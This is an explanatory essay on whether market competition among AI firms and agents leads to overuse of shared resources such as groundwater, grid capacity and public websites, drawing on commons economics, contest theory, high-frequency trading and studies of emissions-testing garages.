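# Whether competition among AI systems harms shared resources

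## Shared resources, competition and selection

The strongest argument that competition among AI systems harms shared resources is that systems which earn more by using up what others depend on will beat systems that use less. Firms that build or use AI compete for customers, and they keep, copy and enlarge the systems that win. Those systems also draw on shared resources. Data centres use electricity and water, driverless cars take up road space, and programs that gather text for training put a load on public websites. If heavier use brings in more money and others bear most of the damage, competition will favour the heavier users, whether or not anyone intends harm.

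In an invented example, two firms, Ash and Birch, sell the same AI service from data centres above the same aquifer, a layer of gravel and sand that holds water. Ash cools its machines by evaporating groundwater. Birch pumps only what the rain replaces and does the rest of its cooling with electric chillers. Ash's method saves it $1 million a year but lowers the water table, so everyone in the valley has to pump from deeper down, at a total extra cost of $3 million a year, of which Ash pays a tenth. Ash ends up $700,000 a year better off, and the valley as a whole $2 million worse off. Ash then cuts its prices, takes some of Birch's customers and builds a second data centre with the same cooling, leaving Birch to copy Ash or shrink.

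### Resources and their prices

The aquifer is a shared resource, meaning that many parties use it, none fully controls it, and one party's use leaves less, or worse, for the others. Economists use a narrower term, common-pool resource, for a shared resource that runs down with use and is expensive, though not necessarily impossible, to keep people out of. *Governing the Commons* (Ostrom, 1990), the best-known study of such resources, includes bridges, parking garages and mainframe computers among them, along with fisheries and groundwater. Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist, later compared them with other goods in her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States* (2009). Food also runs down with use, but a shop can refuse it to people who do not pay. A weather forecast is hard to withhold, but one person's use of it leaves just as much for the next.

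As Ostrom pointed out, a common-pool resource can belong to a government, a private owner, a community or nobody. The term refers to the resource itself, whatever rules govern its use. It is easily confused with open access, a situation in which anyone may draw on a resource and nobody owns or regulates it.

An external cost is a cost of an action that falls on people other than the actor and is not included in the price the actor pays. In the valley, the external cost is $2.7 million a year. A resource is priced if using more of it reduces the user's own gains, other things being equal, and unpriced if it does not. Most real cases lie in between. Ash, for example, pays only a tenth of the cost of lowering the water table.

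| Resource | Does use leave less or worse for others? | How hard is it to keep users out? | What the user pays | What can fall on others |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Electricity | Yes | Easy, with a meter | A rate per unit | Pollution from power stations |
| Grid capacity | Yes, at busy hours | Easy before connection, harder after | Connection and network charges | Part of the cost of new lines, risk of shortages |
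| Groundwater | Yes | Hard | Often only the cost of pumping | Deeper wells, a ruined aquifer |
| Clean air | Yes | Very hard | Often nothing, in some places a fee or permit | Illness, a warmer climate |
| Roads | Yes, when busy | Costly, except on toll roads | Fuel, the driver's own time, some tolls | Other people's delay |
| Public websites | The text no, the server yes | Hard without also blocking readers | The visitor's own connection | Hosting bills, outages |

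Electricity is an ordinary private good and the most fully priced of the six resources. A data centre's power bill gives its operator a good reason to save electricity, but it may give the operator no reason to care whether the lines into the district can carry everyone's load on a hot afternoon, so grid capacity needs its own row. Reading a web page doesn't use it up, but each visit takes a little of the server's capacity, and a program that requests thousands of pages a minute can take all of it. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites small code-hosting sites that went down under the traffic of programs collecting training data.

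### What a market can select

The valley story depends on both a bad incentive and the spread of Ash's way of cooling. Selection is a change in a population that happens because some variants survive or are copied more often than others. *The Units of Selection* (Lewontin, 1970) draws three requirements for it from Darwin's theory: the members of the population must vary, their success must differ in a way that depends on the variation, and they must pass on whatever made the difference. Ash and Birch meet these requirements because they cool their machines differently, the difference affects their prices, and Ash's second data centre inherits the design of the first. If Ash had won customers because it had better sales staff, its pumping might still have spread, but only by accident, and a frugal firm with the same sales staff would have spread frugality.

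The geneticist Lewontin stressed that the three requirements assume very little. They apply to anything that varies, reproduces and inherits, and the inheritance may be cultural. Selection also does not require scarcity. Two strains of bacteria with more broth than they can eat still undergo selection if one divides faster. Selection can therefore occur in an AI market where every firm is growing, just as it can in a shrinking one. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that AI systems will in time meet all three requirements.

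Markets can select at least three kinds of thing: firms, AI models, and the settings and instructions people give to AI agents. Firms grow, fail or get bought, usually over years. Customers drop one AI model, or trained system, for another, and developers build the next version on what sold. *Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics* (2026) proposes simulating this process and tracking measures such as market share and how many users each system keeps. AI agents are systems that take a series of actions toward a goal, usually on behalf of a person or firm, and a user can copy the instructions a competitor gives them in an afternoon.

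Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, isolated this last kind of selection. Twenty agents, all running on one model, answered arithmetic problems for pay. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, with a reworded copy of a successful agent's instructions. In one version the agents paid for every token they produced. Tokens are the short pieces of text developers use to measure a model's output and computing cost. Average token use fell by about half over 25 rounds, although nobody had told the agents about the charge. Accuracy, which had no price in that version, also fell. In the simulation by Willis and colleagues, 512 users compared earnings and tended to copy both the model their more successful peers had chosen and the general attitude, selfish or collective, those peers had asked it to take, so the model and the instruction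 spread together.

The effect of competition on a wasteful trait depends on which of these things has the trait. Ash's water use comes mostly from how the firm cools its buildings, so competition between instructions will barely affect it, except by making answers longer or shorter. The amount of computing per answer depends on both the model and the instructions. Competitive selection pressure is the general term for a market's tendency to keep and copy whatever scores best on what the market rewards.

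### Five conditions

Putting the economics and the selection together gives a test. Competition favours systems that damage a shared resource when all of the following hold.

1. Someone judges rivals on a result, such as price, speed or accuracy. An operator without rivals may waste plenty of water, but then competition is not the reason.
2. Using more of the resource improves that result. If it does not, the frugal system at least draws level, and it wins outright wherever the resource costs its user money.
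3. Others bear most of the cost. If Ash had to pay the full $3 million in order to save $1 million, it would stop pumping out of plain self-interest.
4. Winners grow, or rivals copy them. Otherwise one heavy user remains one heavy user, and the damage stays at that size.
5. No price, rule or agreement corrects this. A charge of more than $700,000 a year on Ash's extra pumping would wipe out its advantage, and so would a cap that both firms had to obey.

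If any of the five conditions fails, the resource may still be damaged, but not because competition selects for it. The second and third conditions can hold to different degrees, and much of the argument about real cases is about how far they hold.

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025) offers a comparable five-part test for coordination failures in general. It requires several independent actors, a choice between restraint and advantage that affects the others, a gain from taking the advantage whatever the others do, a result that is worse for all of them than shared restraint, and obstacles to enforcement. It does not require copying. A bigger difference is that the actors themselves must end up worse off than if they had all shown restraint. Suppose Birch copies Ash, doubling the damage to the aquifer to $6 million. Each firm saves $1 million and pays a tenth of the damage, so each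 is still $400,000 ahead, provided that price competition does not force them to pass the savings on to their customers. The farms and the town bear the other $4.8 million. The two firms are not in a tragedy in Dasdan's sense, and neither has a reason to want a truce.

### Hardin, Ostrom and the fifth condition

The oldest dispute in this field is whether people who share a resource can be expected to correct its overuse themselves. The ecologist Garrett Hardin gave the pessimistic answer in "The Tragedy of the Commons", published in *Science* in 1968. Hardin imagined a pasture open to all. A herder who adds an animal gets the whole benefit of it but bears only a share of the overgrazing, so every herder keeps adding animals. "Ruin is the destination toward which all men rush," Hardin wrote. Aristotle had already remarked that people take least care of what they hold in common, and the economist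 H. Scott Gordon had worked out much the same logic for fisheries in 1954.

Ostrom restated the argument as a game between two herders. If each keeps to half of what the meadow can feed, each makes 10 units of profit. If both overstock, neither makes anything. If only one overstocks, that herder makes 11 and the other loses 1. Each herder therefore earns one unit more by overstocking, whatever the other does, so both overstock and make nothing. A central authority that fines overstocking 2 units reverses the incentive. Hardin, and many after him, concluded that the choice lay between private ownership and state control. But the fine works only if the authority knows whom to fine. Ostrom also considered an authority that makes mistakes. With her figures, the fine changes the herders' behaviour only if the chance of being fined for overstocking is more than 50 percentage points higher than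 the chance of being fined wrongly.

She objected mainly to the assumption that the players are trapped. Unlike prisoners in a cell, herders, fishers and irrigators can often change the rules of their situation, and the question is when they do.

One of her cases is an aquifer problem much like the invented one. In the first half of the twentieth century, cities, water companies and landowners around Los Angeles pumped from the same underground basins. Each paid for its own pumping but not for the extra depth that it imposed on the rest, and whatever one party left in the ground, a rival could take. The law made matters worse, because a user gained rights to water by taking it. Lawyers advised clients to pump what they needed and defend themselves later. In the Raymond Basin, withdrawals had exceeded the rate of natural refilling since 1913. The city of Pasadena, which pumped as much as the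 other 30 producers combined, tried to negotiate a joint cut, failed, and sued in 1937. A state investigation then took until 1943. It put yearly withdrawals at 29,400 acre-feet and the safe amount at 21,900. (An acre-foot is the water that covers an acre to a depth of one foot.)

The parties moved quickly because they had agreed on one set of figures and a judge might otherwise have imposed something worse. Within six months of starting serious talks, all but two of the 32 parties had signed an agreement to cut their pumping proportionally. One of the two signed later and the other never did. The court made the agreement binding in 1944, with an official monitor, and users could lease their shares to one another. By the 1960s the pumping race had ended in all of the area's coastal basins. The solution took a lawsuit, but no outside authority designed it.

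Ostrom studied irrigation systems, fisheries and mountain pastures that had lasted for a long time, in some cases for centuries, and found no single set of rules that worked everywhere. They did share some general principles. Most of the people affected by the rules could help change them. The users, or guards who answered to them, monitored what everyone took, and penalties began small and grew with repeated offences. Monitoring often took little effort because of how the rules worked. Where farmers take turns with the water, for example, the next in line is already standing at the gate. Ostrom reported in her Nobel lecture that a later review covered more than 100 studies of these principles, and that two-thirds supported them as an explanation of which arrangements last.

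Ostrom found, though, that Hardin's prediction of overuse holds up well where users are strangers who cannot communicate. This is a reason to doubt that AI agents will share a resource well by default. Willis and colleagues describe AI assistants that draw on one online service for different users, do not know one another, have no way to negotiate and act too fast for their users to approve each step. Data-centre operators that share an aquifer are in a better position because they are few, they know who the others are, and each one's water use can be metered.

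However, they may have less reason to make a deal than the Los Angeles pumpers, who stood to lose their own water supply. Ostrom limited her analysis to users whose actions do little harm to outsiders. She also noted that trawler operators who can move to other fishing grounds care less about a local fishery's future than the villagers who fish it. Ash is in a similar position to the trawler operators if it can build its third data centre in another valley.

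## Why competitors overuse what they do not pay for

When users cannot make a deal, the amount of overuse depends largely on how many users there are. Economists show this with a simple model in which each user correctly works out what is best for itself, and total use is still too high.

Suppose several firms run AI agents that query the same free public database in batches. A batch would be worth $100 to its sender if the database were idle, but each batch sent in a given hour slows the database and lowers the value of every batch in that hour by $1. If the agents send X batches in total that hour, each is worth 100 − X dollars. Each also costs its sender $20 in computing.

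A firm with the database to itself makes X(80 − X) dollars an hour, which is highest, at $1,600, when it runs 40 batches. A forty-first batch would bring in about $40 more than it costs, but it would also reduce the profit on each of the other 40 by a dollar, so the firm stops at 40.

Now let n firms share the database. A firm that sends x batches makes x(80 − X). One more batch brings it 80 − X, minus a dollar on each of its own x batches. The dollars that the other firms lose do not appear in its accounts. It therefore keeps adding batches until x = 80 − X. If all n firms do the same, X = nx, and total use is

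X = 80n/(n + 1).

| Firms | Batches per firm | Total batches | Joint surplus | Surplus per firm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 40 | 40 | $1,600 | $1,600 |
| 2 | 26.7 | 53.3 | $1,422 | $711 |
| 4 | 16 | 64 | $1,024 | $256 |
| 9 | 8 | 72 | $576 | $64 |
| No limit | Close to 0 | 80 | $0 | $0 |

Adding a second firm raises use by a third but reduces the surplus (value minus cost) by only a ninth. Going from four firms to nine raises use by an eighth but reduces the remaining surplus by almost half.

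The bottom row describes open access. Each batch is worth exactly the $20 it costs, and the firms as a group would be no worse off if the database did not exist. *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource* (Gordon, 1954) made this the central result of fisheries economics. Gordon argued that most of what people call depletion or overexploitation of fisheries happens because the sea yields no economic rent, meaning income above the cost of catching the fish. Rent disappears because any that is left in an open fishery attracts more labour and capital (Copes, 1972, *Factor Rents, Sole Ownership, and the Optimum Level of Fisheries Exploitation*). *On Rents of Fishing Grounds Revisited* (Coelho, 2011) credits the idea to the Danish economist Jens Warming, who published it earlier, in 1911.

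Gordon and Hardin explain overuse differently, which matters for remedies. Karpoff (2021) criticises Hardin for tracing the problem to free will in a world of limited capacity, which makes coercion look like the natural answer. Gordon and the economists who followed him looked at property rights instead. In the database model, the same 40 batches an hour are available whether one firm or nine use the database. The number of firms changes only how much of the damage each firm causes falls on that firm.

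In the model, the database recovers every hour, but damage to an aquifer or a fish stock lasts into the next year, so real overuse can do more harm than the table suggests. The model also includes only harm to users. If the slow database also delayed a hospital that had no control over its use, even a single firm would send too many batches, and reducing the number of competitors would not fully solve the problem.

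The model also doesn't include selection yet. Each firm considers only its own profit, and adding newcomers who copy the highest earner makes the result worse. When two firms send 26.7 batches each, each makes $711. If one of them goes up to 30, its own profit falls to $700, so it has no financial reason to do so, but its rival's profit falls further, to $622. Both firms earn the same amount per batch, so the one that sends more always earns more, as long as a batch brings in more than it costs. If newcomers keep copying whichever firm is ahead, total use climbs to 80 batches and the surplus disappears, even with only two firms. This happens only if newcomers compare firms at the same database. If they could compare firms across several databases, they would see that a restrained pair earns more than a greedy one.

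### Charges, bargains and owners

A charge can bring use back to 40. At that level, one more batch costs all the users together $40. Its sender already bears 40/n of this through its own slower queries, so the charge has to cover the rest:

charge per batch = 40(1 − 1/n).

The charge is zero for a single firm, $20 for two, $30 for four, and close to $40 for a large number. We can check this by calling the charge t. Each firm now stops at x = 80 − t − X, so X = (80 − t)n/(n + 1). With the charge above, X = 40 for any n.

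The British economist Arthur Pigou made the classic case for such charges, now called Pigovian taxes, in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920). John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick had already written in the nineteenth century about how the pursuit of private gain can harm others, but they hesitated to recommend state action because they feared it might do more damage than the market (Medema, 2020).

Someone has to estimate the damage per unit, meter each user and collect from all of them. The charge also has to fall on the right thing. Plott pointed out in *Externalities and Corrective Taxes* that Pigou and many later writers taxed a factory's product, when the harm came from its smoke. A tax on the product gives the factory no reason to look for a cleaner way to make it. In the earlier valley example, a tax on AI services would raise Ash's and Birch's costs alike and leave Ash's cooling as attractive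 as before, while a tax on groundwater would fall almost entirely on Ash.

Charges also have a political problem, because they can leave firms worse off. In the model, four firms make $256 each without a charge. With the $30 charge, each sends 10 batches, keeps $10 on each and makes $100, while the collector takes in $1,200. The combined total of $1,600 is the most the database can yield, but each firm gains only if it gets back more than $156. The refund has to be a fixed sum, because a refund that grew with a firm's use would cancel part of the charge.

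Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, argued that the parties could reach an efficient arrangement without a tax, whoever held the rights to begin with, if bargaining cost nothing and the law said clearly who had which rights. In the valley, Ash gains $700,000 a year from its pumping and everyone else loses $2.7 million. If the neighbours have a right to an undisturbed water table, Ash would have to pay them at least $2.7 million a year for permission, so it stops pumping. If Ash has the right to pump, the neighbours can offer it, say, $1 million a year to stop, which leaves Ash $300,000 better off and them $1.7 million better off. The pumping ends in both cases, although the neighbours would prefer the first.

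Coase knew that bargaining has costs, and in practice they are the most important part of his argument. If the neighbours are 200 farms, each would rather let the other 199 pay. Paying Ash to stop may also attract a third firm that threatens to pump in order to be paid. Someone must also enforce the deal. The four firms at the database could agree to send 10 batches each, which would raise each firm's profit from $256 to $400. But if three keep to the agreement, the fourth can send 25 batches and make $625, leaving the others with $250 each, slightly less than they made without an agreement. The Los Angeles pumpers in Ostrom's study had a court and an official monitor to prevent this kind of cheating.

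The third possibility is a single owner. If it ran its own agents on the database, it would choose 40 batches in its own interest. If it sold access to a very large number of users instead, it would earn the most by charging $40 a batch, which is the right charge, and it would not need a regulator to find that price. With only four users, the same price would cut use to 32 batches, which is slightly too low.

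Ownership prevents overuse only if the owner can keep out people who do not pay and the property covers the whole resource. Oil can fail the second condition because several landowners may sit above one reservoir, and each has a reason to pump before the others do. Nobody can fence off the air. Ruffin's *Externalities, Markets, and Government Policy* concludes that theory cannot choose between taxes and other remedies without a detailed look at the institutions in each case. For AI, the right remedy probably depends on the resource. A meter and a charge suit groundwater, a few data-centre operators may be able to bargain over a local power line, and a website owner can set terms for access if the owner can tell AI agents from human readers.

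### When competition saves resources

Once users pay the full cost of a resource, competition remains just as strong but now favours those who need less of it. Suppose the valley charges Ash for all the damage its pumping does to others. Birch's chillers then cost $2 million a year less than Ash's system. Birch can cut its prices, take customers and build the next data centre, and Ash has to copy Birch or shrink.

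The same thing happens with any input that has a price. If two firms sell the same answers, the one that uses half as much electricity per answer can charge less and still make money. A firm without rivals would also like a smaller power bill, but a firm in a competitive market may need one to survive. In the simulated market of Pilgrim and colleagues, charging for tokens was enough to make agents with shorter answers spread.

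Solow (1974), in *La economía de los recursos o los recursos de la economía*, the Spanish version of a lecture to American economists, expected this kind of saving to continue. If the future was like the past, he argued, the natural resources needed per unit of output would keep falling substantially for a long time. Even if use per unit falls, total use can grow because the economy grows or because of rebound, the extra use that follows when something becomes cheaper.

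When only some resources are priced, competition can either protect or harm the unpriced ones. Electricity bills rarely include all the damage from power stations, but a firm that saves electricity to cut its bill also reduces that damage, because the two rise and fall together. But a data centre can often use less electricity for cooling by evaporating more water, so if electricity is expensive and groundwater is nearly free, competition favours firms that use more water to save electricity. A higher electricity price would then put more strain on the aquifer.

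### Monopolists and conservation

A fall in joint profits does not by itself show that competition is wasteful, so the database model's apparent support for a monopoly does not extend to every market. The same equations describe n firms that make a product for $20 a unit and sell it at a price of 100 − X, where X is total sales. As in the database model, more firms mean more output and lower joint profits, down to zero. But when extra sales lower the price, buyers gain what sellers lose, whereas nobody gains the value lost when an extra batch slows the database. Counting both buyers and sellers, the product market yields $2,400 under a single seller and $3,200 under unlimited competition. The waste in the database comes from the slowdown that firms impose on one another.

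However, a monopolist tends to sell less, which can spare a resource. Solow remarked in the same lecture that a monopolist will generally exhaust a mine more slowly than a competitive industry facing the same demand, and so serves the conservationist's aim.

The reasoning starts from a rule the economist Harold Hotelling published in 1931. A mine owner can dig now and invest the proceeds, or leave the ore in the ground. Owners will do some of each only if the price, after extraction costs, is rising at the rate of interest. A monopolist does the same calculation using marginal revenue instead of price. Marginal revenue is the price of one more unit minus what the seller loses by lowering the price of all the others.

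Suppose 80 units of ore cost nothing to dig and will be sold over two decades. In each decade the price is 100 minus the number of units sold that decade, and money invested in the first decade grows by half by the second. Competing owners sell 52 units in the first decade at a price of 48, and 28 in the second at a price of 72. A monopolist sells 42 and then 38, and its marginal revenue is 16 in the first decade and 24 in the second. The competitors' price and the monopolist's marginal revenue both rise by half, as invested money does, so neither has a reason to move a unit from one decade to the other.

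How far this generalises depends on demand and costs. *Monopoly and the Rate of Extraction of Exhaustible Resources* (Stiglitz, 1976) showed that if digging is free and a 1% price rise always cuts sales by the same percentage, a monopolist and a competitive industry extract at exactly the same rate. The monopolist wants to sell all the ore eventually, so it could gain only by changing when it sells, and under these assumptions no change in timing helps. It conserves more than competitors would if buyers become more sensitive to price over time, perhaps because substitutes appear. It also conserves more if price sensitivity stays constant but extraction is costly. If buyers become less sensitive, it would like to extract faster than competitors would, but speculators who can store the ore cheaply may stop it by buying early and selling later.

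Extraction can be too slow. In Stiglitz's model the monopolist conserves too much, and people today could extract faster, compensate later generations, and still be better off. But Solow thought there were good reasons to suspect that markets generally use up resources too soon, one being that future generations cannot bid in today's markets. If he is right, some of the monopolist's delay is beneficial.

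Neither result is about unpaid costs, though. A mine's owner has one less unit to sell later for every unit sold today, but Ash does not own the aquifer. If Ash became the only AI seller in the valley, it would probably sell less and so pump less, but it would have no more reason than before to save water on each answer.

A monopolist's low output also complicates the use of charges, as the economist James Buchanan showed in 1969. Suppose the product above has one seller, who sells 40 units at $60, and each unit does $10 of damage to outsiders. The best output, counting the damage, would be 70 units, so the monopolist already makes too little. A $10 tax on each unit would improve a competitive market, but it makes this one worse by cutting output to 35.

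The answer changes when the damage is greater. *Effluent taxation in monopoly markets*, which builds on work by the economists Asch and Seneca, identifies the critical factor as the size of the external cost relative to the monopolist's margin, the gap between its price and its cost. The margin here is $40. If each unit does $50 of damage, the best output is 30. Without a tax, output is 40. A full $50 tax cuts it to 15, which is worse than no tax, while a $20 tax brings it to 30. If each unit does $60 of damage, a full tax is better than none, but a partial tax is still best.

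Buchanan's problem is most serious when each unit of output does a fixed amount of damage, so the firm can reduce total damage only by producing less. If Ash could switch to chillers, a charge on groundwater would also change how it cools its machines, and the benefit of that change might outweigh the lost output.

### Contests

Competition can also waste resources whose users pay the full price. This happens in a contest, where the reward depends on beating rivals and each side's spending partly cancels the other's. Lobbying for a licence is a standard example. Corchón explains in *The theory of contests* that much of economics studies voluntary trade in things whose ownership is settled. Contest theory studies situations where people's efforts determine who gets something.

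The economist Gordon Tullock published the best-known model in 1980. Each of n rivals spends some amount, and each one's chance of winning a prize V equals its share of the total spending. If a rival spends x and the total is T, its expected profit is Vx/T − x. An extra dollar raises its chances by (T − x)/T², so it stops when V(T − x)/T² = 1. With equal rivals, T = nx, and this works out to

total spending = V(n − 1)/n.

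Two rivals competing for a $100 million prize spend $25 million each, or $50 million in total. Four rivals spend $75 million in total, and nine spend almost $89 million. The two rivals each have a 50% chance of winning, the same as if each had spent $1 million. The contest is an extreme form of the shared database because more spending adds nothing to the prize and only changes who gets it.

Charging rivals the full price of a resource does not reduce what they spend on competing for a prize. If they compete by buying electricity and its price doubles, they buy half as much and spend the same amount. A smaller prize does reduce their spending proportionally.

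In this model, rivals who each maximise their own profit never use up the whole prize, however many there are, but selection can lead them to do so. Leininger's *Is it really Overdissipation* contrasts this usual solution with behaviour that survives evolution among a finite number of players. Selection can raise spending for the same reason that use of the database rose to 80. A rival may lose money by spending more, but if the others lose even more, it still looks like a success to copy. With two rivals and a $100 million prize, the spending that no rival can beat in relative terms is $50 million each, which uses up the whole prize.

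People in laboratory contests also often overspend. *Evolutionary equilibrium in contests* cites several experiments, and surveys of many more, in which players spent more than the standard model predicts. Overconfidence is one possible cause. According to *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests* (2025), it always draws in more entrants and can push total spending above the value of the prize. When overconfidence is low relative to the number of players, an increase in it makes each player spend more. Past a certain point, a further increase makes each player spend less, because players who think their spending is very effective see less need for it.

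### The race in high-speed trading

Competition between automated stock-trading programs has been measured unusually well. Trading firms post offers to buy and sell shares, which lets other investors trade whenever they like. Suppose a firm is offering shares at £10.00 when news arrives that makes them worth £10.02. The firm's program tries to cancel the offer, while other programs try to buy at the old price. The exchange handles messages one at a time in the order they arrive, so the fastest program wins, even if it is ahead by only a few millionths of a second.

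*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) argued that this is a flaw in the design of exchanges. Everyone sees the same news, so the winner contributes no new information about what a share is worth. Firms still have good reason to invest in speed. They have paid for engineers, microwave links between cities, cables under oceans, hardware to replace their trading software, and space on the roofs of exchanges. According to the paper, this competition raised the speed a firm needed to catch the opportunities without making them smaller or rarer.

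The size of the problem was hard to measure because ordinary market data record only the winners. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) uses the London Stock Exchange's message records, which also include failed orders and cancellations that came too late. The sample was 2.2 billion messages over 43 trading days in 2015, according to NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*. The average share in the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's largest listed companies, had 537 races a day, about one a minute. The winner most often led by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. In about 4% of races, the winner's message arrived second but was processed first because of small random delays in the exchange's computers.

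The average race was worth only about £2, and a fifth of them lost money within a second. But races made up 22% of trading volume in these shares, and six firms accounted for 82% of the wins and 87% of the losses. Other investors pay for the races through the spread, the gap between buying and selling prices, because a firm that posts offers has to charge enough to cover its losses in races. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending the races would cut investors' trading costs, as measured by the spread, by 17%. They put the total at stake in the world's stock markets at around $5 billion a year.

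That figure is extrapolated from one exchange, and it measures the prize, not what firms spend to win it. With six equal rivals, Tullock's formula would put spending at five-sixths of the prize, a little over $4 billion. This is only a rough guide, because in a speed race the fastest firm wins nearly every time and the second-fastest gets little for its money. Aquilina and colleagues accept that the move from trading floors to computers has lowered trading costs overall, so it would be wrong to blame computerised trading as a whole.

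Budish and colleagues propose replacing continuous trading with frequent auctions, held perhaps every tenth of a second. The exchange would collect all the orders that arrived in the interval, treat them as simultaneous and match them at a single price. A lead of 10 millionths of a second would then matter only if the news came in the last 10 millionths of a second before an auction, which is one ten-thousandth of the time. In the example, the programs that wanted the £10.00 shares would also have to outbid each other, which would push the price towards £10.02 and leave little profit. The auctions would remove most of the reason to build microwave links, so no one would have to tax the links or limit their number.

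### When the spending is useful

Tullock's model counts everything that rivals spend as a loss. This is reasonable when traders compete to be a few millionths of a second faster, but wrong for many other contests. The economists Michael Baye and Heidrun Hoppe showed in 2003 that some models of innovation and patent races have the same strategic structure as Tullock's contest. A firm lobbying for a licence and a firm racing for a patent can face identical incentives, even though the patent race may produce a medicine.

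The model therefore needs an extra term for what outsiders gain. If four rivals spend $75 million on a $100 million prize, and each dollar also brings outsiders 40 cents of benefit, the net waste falls to $45 million. If each dollar brings outsiders more than a dollar of benefit, the contest does more good than harm, and the rivals may be spending too little. Research often benefits outsiders because they can learn from it without paying for it. Rivalry can also give buyers better products or show them which supplier is most capable. Duplication reduces the gain, since outsiders benefit little when a second firm discovers the same thing a month later.

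Whether competition between AI developers wastes computing depends on what the computing achieves. If two firms train larger models to win the same customers, and the models become more useful, customers benefit from the spending. If the extra training only decides which firm ranks first, most of it is waste. In both cases, generating the electricity may cause pollution that the firms do not pay for. If it does, competition adds to the overuse of an unpriced resource, because the firms use electricity they would not have needed if both had held back.

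## Evidence from ordinary markets on competition and pollution

In theory, competition can either waste a shared resource or save it, so measurements are needed to show which happens in a given market. Some of the best measurements come from the car trade. Exhaust harms people other than the customer, governments have tested cars for it for decades, and the industry ranges from corner garages to some of the world's largest companies. Like car businesses, AI firms sell to customers who can go elsewhere, and their products can do harm that those customers do not notice.

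### Lenient garages in New York

Many American states require regular emissions tests and license private garages to do them. The driver, who wants to pass, chooses and pays the garage. Other people who breathe the air would prefer an honest test, but they are not the garage's customers.

Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, studied 28 million vehicle emissions tests at 11,423 stations in New York State between 2007 and 2010. They measured local competition by counting the other stations within 0.2 miles, or about two city blocks, and found an average of 1.6. They then compared pass rates, adjusting for neighbourhood and each car's make, model, age and mileage. Overall, 93% of tests ended in a pass, and each additional rival raised that rate by 0.089 percentage points. Since only 7% of tests ended in failure, each rival turned about one failure in 80 into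 a pass. The first rival probably had about three times that effect, and pass rates kept rising until there were five or six rivals.

Garages had a financial reason to be lenient. Owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same station the next year, and a garage that lost a customer lost that customer's repair business. Service and repairs on a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee, for example, cost an estimated $2,200 a year, and garages typically keep about half of what they charge for such work as gross profit. Failing a car might bring in a repair job immediately, but the owner could also have the car retested at another garage.

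Places with many garages differ in other ways from places with few, so Bennett and colleagues looked for signs that competition itself caused the leniency. They found that nearby rivals made no difference to leniency at 442 stations that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, or to leniency towards luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch garages.

The most telling evidence concerns a form of cheating in which a mechanic erases a car's stored fault codes just before the emissions test. Erasing the codes also resets several indicators, which come back only after the car has been driven for a while. The rules allowed two missing indicators on cars from model years 1996 to 2000 but only one on newer cars, so the trick worked better on the older ones. Each additional rival garage raised the pass rate of the older cars by about 0.25 percentage points and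 had almost no effect on the newer ones. This difference also counts against the more charitable explanation that competition stopped garages from failing good cars to sell repairs. If that were the main reason, newer cars should have benefited too.

Bennett and colleagues accept that they cannot prove causation, because garages choose where to open. They estimate that competition produced at least 39,000 extra passes over the four years, and suggest that the added pollution could equal that of a million more cars on the road. The million-car figure is probably too high, because it depends on each extra pass going to a car that pollutes about 20 times as much as the average car. That level is typical of the worst 1% of cars, but 7% of cars fail.

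### Fixed prices and the Swedish comparison

New York fixed the price of a test at about $27 in and around New York City and $11 elsewhere. Strict garages could not compensate by charging less, and new ones could not attract customers with introductory offers, so garages competed mainly on the result. New garages were under particular pressure, since 40% of them closed in their first year and another 34% in their second. Each nearby rival raised new garages' pass rates about four times as much as those of established garages.

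Letting car inspection stations set their own prices does not seem to stop competition from making them more lenient. Sweden ended its state monopoly on car inspections in July 2010. It let stations set their own prices and barred them from doing repairs, so they had no repair business to protect. By August 2015 the number of stations had grown from about 190 to 422. Habte and Holm (2022), in *Competition Makes Inspectors More Lenient*, analysed 22.5 million inspections and found that stations with more competition passed a larger share of cars. An earlier version of the study, in Habte (2018), *Essays on competition and consumer choice*, estimated that one more competitor raised the pass rate by 0.43 to 0.86 percentage points. Since about 29% of cars failed, this is 1.5 to 3% of all failures, at least as large a share as in New York. The comparison is rough, because the Swedish study defined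 local markets by how far drivers travelled.

Some of the extra Swedish passes may have been deserved. Stations charge for re-inspecting a failed car, so a station without rivals can make money by failing cars that should pass. In the theoretical model that accompanies the Swedish data, competition lowers the failure rate by limiting this practice. Competition also led to longer opening hours, and Habte estimates that having stations closer to home was worth around 100 Swedish kronor to the average car owner. Drivers gained from all of these changes, including any undeserved passes, which harmed other people.

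### Buyers who want cleaner cars

Competition should work differently if customers dislike pollution. Aghion, Bénabou and colleagues (2023), in *Environmental Preferences and Technological Choices*, start with a model of two carmakers whose cars are equally clean. Price competition eats into their profits. If one of them invents a cleaner car, and buyers care about pollution, it can charge more and escape the price war. The probability that a firm with a chance to do research succeeds is

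z = Δ(1 − γ^(−δ))/κ.

Here Δ is the strength of competition, from ½ if the two firms collude completely to 1 if they do not collude. The invention makes cars γ times cleaner, δ is how much buyers care about pollution, and κ is how costly research is. If buyers do not care, δ is zero, the bracket is zero, and neither firm works on a cleaner car, however strong the competition. If the invention would halve emissions and δ and κ are both 1, moving from full collusion to full competition raises the probability of success from 25% to 50%. If buyers care half as much (δ = ½), the probability rises only from 15% to 29%.

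However, competition also makes cars cheaper, so people buy more of them. In the example with δ = 1, total pollution rises by 43% even though clean inventions become twice as common. If research is much cheaper (κ = 0.55), pollution falls by 18%. These figures cover a single period. Both firms can use the cleaner design in the next period, so the benefits of invention build up over time.

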